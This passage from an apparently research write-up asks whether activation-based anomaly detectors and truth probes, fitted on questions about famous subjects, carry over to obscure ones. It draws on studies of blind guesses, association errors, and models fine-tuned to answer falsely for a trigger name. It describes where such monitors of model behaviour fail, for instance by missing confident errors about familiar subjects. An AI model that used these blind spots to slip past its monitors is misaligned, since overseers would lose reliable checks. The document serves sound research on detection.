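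The study compares only extremes, so it doesn't show whether activations change gradually as names become less famous or abruptly when the model stops recognising them. If the change is abrupt, adding moderately obscure questions to the trusted set would help only if some included names the model doesn't recognise.

There is less direct evidence about training frequency. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often names appear in the training text of OLMo models with how popular the models judged them to be. The models gave these judgements in words, so the results show that the models retain information about frequency, but not where in their activations it is held.

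### Obscure questions may also reduce the spread

The calculations so far treat difficulty as shifting the whole group of activations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that activations can also become more alike when a model can't recall the answer. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the wrong answers into two kinds.

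In an association error, the model draws on something it has learned about the subject but gives the wrong fact, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Other errors might be called blind guesses, because the model makes little use of the subject's name. To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. They called a mistake an association error if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Many correct answers presumably fall below that average too, so the model probably made real use of the name in some of the "guesses".

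Blind guesses were most common for obscure subjects. In Llama, they made up 94% of answers about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 34% of answers about the third with the most. Association errors rose from 1% to 14% between the same two groups.

At layer 25 of Llama, the final activations for two different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was about the same for association errors, but about 0.5 for blind guesses. The researchers explain that in blind guesses, little information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, so the activations mostly reflect the wording that all the prompts share.

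When a detector scores activations by their distance from the mean, lower variance can offset a shift. If moving to obscure subjects halved the variance in every direction without moving the mean, the average squared distance would also halve, and obscure questions would look less anomalous than famous ones. A detector with a cut-off set on easy questions would then miss anomalies rather than raise false alarms. In the study's plots, blind guesses also formed a cluster separate from correct answers, so there was some shift. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the layer and the prompts.

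These results concern obscure subjects that the model got wrong. A detector's worst false alarms would be on correct answers about obscure subjects, but only about 5% of answers about the least-viewed subjects were correct. The number of correct answers about small towns that a detector flags would depend heavily on whether their activations resemble those for famous subjects or those for blind guesses.

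### Difficulty in mathematics and coding

Several studies have looked for a direction that tracks difficulty more generally, but they use mathematics and programming problems, which require reasoning more than recall. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants on competition mathematics. The best correlation was 0.81 on programming contests and only 0.58 on school-level word problems, whose difficulty scores came from the success rates of other language models.

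Those comparisons use different problems for each kind of difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared both kinds on the same competition problems. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. The lowest value came from GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, where it reasons at length before answering and its success is harder to predict beforehand.

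Human difficulty may be easy to read from activations partly because it shows in the wording. A baseline that used only the words in each problem had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. Still, the result matters for trusted sets in mathematics, because a set limited to problems that people can verify would differ from the remaining problems along a direction that the activations represent strongly.

Lugoloobi and Russell also shifted the activations of a small mathematics model along the difficulty direction. Shifting them towards "easy" improved the model's accuracy on problems of every difficulty, largely by stopping it from repeating itself until it reached its output limit. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour to some extent, but it may partly control how long the model writes. That effect could not change a yes-or-no answer about a city, because the answer is too short.

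### Whether difficulty overlaps with truth

If the direction for difficulty were also the direction for truth, removing the effect of obscurity would remove part of what distinguishes a false answer, making it harder to detect. But there may be no single truth direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) estimated a direction for correct answers from fifty labelled examples and found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. It also cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a truth direction carried over between different kinds of fact. Factual recall could therefore have its own truth direction, and any overlap with difficulty has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

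For recall, the best evidence comes from probes that Cheang and colleagues trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table compares a probe on the final activations with a score based only on the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Comparison with correct answers | Probe, Llama | Page views, Llama | Probe, Mistral | Page views, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
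| Association errors | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Page views alone did almost as well as the probe at identifying blind guesses, and the probe did much worse when fame was no help. A probe trained on both famous and obscure subjects could therefore appear to detect truth while mostly detecting whether the model recognises the subject. The remaining scores of 0.69 and 0.63 suggest that there is a little information about truth beyond fame.

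An anomaly detector fitted on correct answers about famous cities is even less likely to distinguish unfamiliar answers from wrong ones, because its training data contains no wrong answers. It could flag a correct answer about Birdsville as anomalous and miss a familiar-looking mistake about Sydney. EleutherAI's anomalies differ because Bob's name triggers the model to switch rules and may have its own effect on the activations.

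Researchers could measure the overlap that matters for those anomalies with the existing city questions. They would subtract the average activations for large cities from those for small ones, using only Alice prompts with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They would then do the same for Alice and Bob on cities of similar size, and calculate the cross term from the two differences. No published study of the quirky models seems to have done this. All the questions would need the same wording. Brzezinka found that fame probes trained on other subjects did noticeably worse on cities when the city questions were worded differently from the rest. With matching wording, their AUROC was at least 0.999.

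## Tests on unmodified models, from well-known facts to obscure ones

The quirky models are trained to answer incorrectly for Bob. Ordinary language models make errors without such training, especially about obscure facts, and researchers have built many detectors for these errors. Most are probes trained on the activations of answers that people have labelled right or wrong. An anomaly detector gets no labelled wrong answers, so results from these probes apply to it only by analogy.

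### How far the analogy goes

A linear probe scores activations x as w·x, where w is a learned weight vector. If harder questions shift every example by the same δ, every score changes by w·δ, so the ranking among the hard questions stays the same. Their ranking by Mahalanobis distance can change. In the earlier two-dimensional example with δ = (3, 0) and a = (−2, 0), the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.82 on easy questions to 0.10 on hard ones. A probe that had learned the direction of a from labelled examples would have an AUROC of 0.92 on both.

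The probe's cut-off would still fail on hard questions. If the user sets it halfway between the two easy groups, it catches 84% of easy anomalies and flags 16% of easy normal answers. On hard questions, it catches only 2% of anomalies, because the shift has moved both groups to the normal side of the cut-off.

If a probe trained on labelled answers ranks hard answers well, that is therefore weak evidence that an anomaly detector would too. A probe's failure is more informative, because if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones after training on both, a detector that reads the same activations but trains without wrong answers probably can't either.

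### Answering hard questions after training on easy ones

The most optimistic result about easy training data comes from a related task, answering questions rather than detecting wrong answers. Hase and colleagues gave models solved examples that were either easy or hard, then measured their accuracy on hard test questions. They mostly used Llama 2 70B with up to ten examples in the prompt, and repeated the tests with linear probes and fine-tuning. Their main measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide:

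gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The gap recovered is the accuracy gained from easy examples divided by the accuracy gained from hard examples, with both gains measured on hard questions. If a model scored 60% with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, the gap recovered would be 8/10, or 80%.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
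|---|---|---|---|
| School science | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 96% (±10) |
| MMLU science and maths | high school | college | 97% (±59) |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts to combine | 72% (±93) |
| GSM8k, maths word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% (±60) |

Two other ways of ranking the science questions gave 98% and 100%. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.08. StrategyQA, the closest of the four to factual recall, has an interval of −21% to 165%. Its difficulty measure counts how many facts a question combines, not how obscure they are.

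The benefit was smaller when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. The model may start relying on an internal representation of truth that works the same way at every level of difficulty. To check whether the examples were only teaching the answer format, they substituted trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on which examples the prompt contained, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

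If such a representation exists, a detector might be able to use it too, but these results don't show that. The linear probe in this study scores each possible answer to a question and picks the highest. If an obscure topic shifts the activations for all four answers in the same way, the shift doesn't change which one scores highest. An error detector has to compare answers to different questions, where the shift no longer cancels out. The linear probes were also less reliable than prompting and fine-tuning, the only methods for which the paper reports consistently high recovery across datasets.

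The same study is relevant to whether to pay experts to verify harder answers for a trusted set. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, a probe trained on a fixed budget of easy labels usually did better on hard questions than one trained on hard labels. On MMLU, easy labels also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. An anomaly detector may benefit more from hard examples than these probes did, because extra easy examples improve the estimate of the trusted mean and covariance but do not show how far correct answers move when questions get harder.

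### Error detectors on harder questions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They made the statements harder without making the cities more obscure. The simplest statements place one city in a country, such as Paris in France. Others add a negation or join two facts, and the hardest require counting, such as the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat version of the Llama model that Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned.

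Probes trained on the simple statements became significantly less accurate when a statement required a few more steps. Control probes, trained and tested on the same type of statement, were almost perfect from the early or middle layers for single facts, negations and pairs of facts. For statements that required counting over five or six cities, they could distinguish true from false only in later layers. One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that a detector fitted at a layer that suits simple facts reads activations from before the model has worked out the harder answer.

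The results on negated statements show the risk of choosing a layer using only easy data. At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements was almost perfect on new plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. This would happen if the probe had learned whether the city and country match, because it would then label the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but a user who had only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

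*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested probes that predict whether an answer is correct, using a version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1. The probes transferred well between two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, a harder competition, probes trained on either set were less well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched the actual share of correct answers less closely. A cut-off set on the easier problems would then give a different error rate on the harder ones, as in the two-dimensional example.

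*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), an older paper, is the closest thing to a test of transfer for factual recall. It trained probes on true and false statements from the T-REx dataset and tested them on statements made from PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. The models answered only 14 to 23% of the PopQA questions correctly. Changing the dataset lowered the probes' area under the precision-recall curve by 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model. This is a large loss, since half the statements were true and guessing would therefore score 0.5. The probe for Mistral 7B, the model that answered the fewest questions correctly, lost the most. But the source and wording of the statements changed along with the difficulty, so obscurity may account for only part of the loss.

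A detector trained on both famous and obscure people did much better. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates how uncertain a model is about each part of a text it has written. On biographies by Qwen3-14B, it had an AUROC of 0.953 for people with more than 100,000 Wikipedia views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. The paper presents this as evidence that activations carry useful signals even for people outside the training distribution. But the detector was also trained on obscure people, so the result doesn't show how well one trained only on famous people would work on obscure ones.

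The test shows that the activations contain usable information about obscure people. In the raw training data, the average uncertainty was 0.48 for obscure people and 0.16 for famous ones, so a detector could have done fairly well by recognising which people were famous. The test set was balanced to make these averages almost equal, and the AUROCs are separate for each group. The detector must therefore have distinguished more certain claims from less certain ones about similarly obscure people. But a detector of uncertainty would miss false claims for which the model's uncertainty is low.

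### Familiarity instead of truth

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might mostly detect whether the model recognises the subject. If so, it would miss confident errors about familiar subjects and flag correct answers about obscure ones.

Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B can be used to estimate how well a detector would do if it relied only on a subject's fame. The model correctly answered 52% of questions about the most-viewed third of subjects and 5% of those about the least-viewed third. If the middle third is left out and the other two groups have equal numbers of questions, a detector that flags every answer about the least-viewed third and none about the most-viewed third would have an AUROC of 0.79. Within either group, it would do no better than guessing because it gives every answer the same score.

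| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed third (no alarms) | 52 | 48 |
| Least-viewed third (all flagged) | 5 | 95 |

The detector flags every correct answer about an obscure subject, even though it flags only 9% of correct answers overall. A low overall false-alarm rate can hide the failure that matters most for a question about an obscure place such as Birdsville.

Real probes do better than this, though not by much when the error concerns something the model associates with the subject. Cheang and colleagues' probe on the final activations follows a method from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). As described earlier, this probe separated blind guesses from correct answers well but struggled with association errors. Other methods had the same weakness:

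| What the method reads (Llama) | Blind guesses | Association errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Each probe was trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the same kind as those in its test, so a mismatch between training and test data doesn't explain the low scores for association errors. The activations seem to contain little that separates these errors from correct answers, which would limit an anomaly detector too.

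Cheang and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of error carries over to another. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made blind guesses and to keep its correct answers to other questions. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to blind guesses but only 28% of those that had led to association errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. As the familiarity explanation predicts, the model failed to refuse most questions that had led to association errors and refused some that it had answered correctly, although it's unclear whether the latter were mainly about obscure people.

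After training on association errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors and 23.5% of those that had led to blind guesses. Cheang and colleagues suggest that association errors vary too much for the model to learn a common pattern.

Probes that run before the model answers provide indirect support for the familiarity explanation. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be correct. Such a probe may detect that the model can probably answer the question, rather than that a particular answer is true. A classifier that read only the question's text, using another model's embeddings, did slightly better than the probes on the dataset it was trained on. Some of what a correctness probe appears to learn may therefore be visible in the question's text, perhaps in the names it mentions.

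### Errors about things a model knows

How much the missed errors matter depends on how common they are. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two scientists fitted a description. It also tested them separately on the two facts needed to choose, one that ruled out the wrong scientist and one that fitted the right one. A version of Claude labelled "Claude-low" got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. At most 5.5% of its errors were due to knowing neither fact.

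A familiarity detector would probably miss most of these mistakes, since the model could recall the relevant facts when asked directly. But the questions were designed to make models confuse two people, so such errors are probably less common in ordinary use. They would also be rare for very obscure subjects, as association errors were in Cheang and colleagues' data.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) found evidence against a simple link between fame and undetectable errors. It studied errors that a model repeats consistently across attempts, which makes them hard to catch by comparing answers. If these errors were mostly about famous subjects, a subject's popularity should predict which errors are consistent. On PopQA, its AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. The study used models that refine a whole answer over several steps, and these may recall facts differently from models that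 write one word at a time. Consistent errors may also differ from association errors, because a model could repeat a blind guess.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found only a small effect of familiarity on truth probes. It measured how often probes withdrew earlier judgements when the researchers introduced invented or fictional content. For statements about medicines and word definitions, unfamiliar invented content often caused more withdrawals than familiar fiction, but this pattern did not stand out for city locations. The withdrawal rate was almost always below 10%, so familiarity can influence a truth probe without being the only thing it measures.

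### Famous subjects and successful recall

"Familiarity" could mean that the subject is famous or that the model has recalled something about it. A detector that measures fame would give every obscure subject a high anomaly score, while one that measures recall could give a low score to a correct answer about Birdsville if the model had retrieved the fact.

A recall detector might even work better on harder questions. In Cheang and colleagues' data for Llama, blind guesses made up 71% of errors about the most-viewed subjects and 99% of errors about the least-viewed ones. A detector that caught every blind guess and nothing else would catch a larger share of the errors on hard questions than on easy ones. This is a best case, because the line between a blind guess and an association error is somewhat arbitrary.

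The advantage also depends on how often a guess is right. Cheang and colleagues asked for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, which a model rarely guesses correctly. The EleutherAI questions allow only yes or no. If a model recalls the answer to 5% of hard yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, with half of its guesses right, a detector that perfectly separates recall from guessing would flag 47.5 of every 52.5 correct answers, or about 90%. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones would be only about 0.55. Even if it is justified in flagging lucky guesses, the detector would be of little use for finding false answers.

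Detectors also differ in how they respond to obscure names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) trained probes to distinguish famous Polish names from invented ones, then applied them to real names of every level of fame. The real names were divided into ten equal groups by Wikipedia views, and the real names used for training came only from the three most viewed groups. This tests transfer from famous names to obscure ones, but the probes were trained to detect whether a name was real rather than whether an answer was correct.

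| Model | Rank correlation of probe score with fame | Correct answers, least famous tenth | Correct answers, most famous tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 6% | 68% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | – | 43% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | – | 16% |

For Bielik, a Polish model, the familiarity score and the share of correct answers were both higher for more famous names. A cut-off set on famous names would flag a larger share of obscure ones, and most answers about obscure names were wrong. For Qwen3, the score hardly changed with fame, so a cut-off set on famous names should cause few extra alarms on obscure ones. But Qwen3 was usually wrong even about the most famous names, so a detector that cleared them would mostly accept wrong answers.

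Training text seems to explain part of the difference. The correlation was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish text. A detector's response to obscure towns could similarly depend on how much text about their region the model was trained on.

Familiarity may still help predict errors beyond what fame explains. Brzezinka reports that the probe's score helped predict errors by Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B even after accounting for page views and the type of name, but elsewhere in the paper calls this an open question. Detectors that read the finished answer predicted errors better on average than probes that ran before the model answered.

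None of these studies compared an error detector trained only on famous subjects with one trained on obscure subjects, using obscure subjects to test both. Such a comparison should include right and wrong answers about the same subjects, to check that the detector responds to more than fame. If a model correctly names a politician's spouse but gets the politician's birthplace wrong, a detector that responds only to the politician's fame will score both answers the same.

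The main practical difficulty would be finding enough correct answers about obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama was 5% accurate on the least-viewed subjects. At that rate, collecting 200 correct answers for a test set would take about 4,000 questions, and collecting 1,000 more to train a separate detector would take another 20,000.
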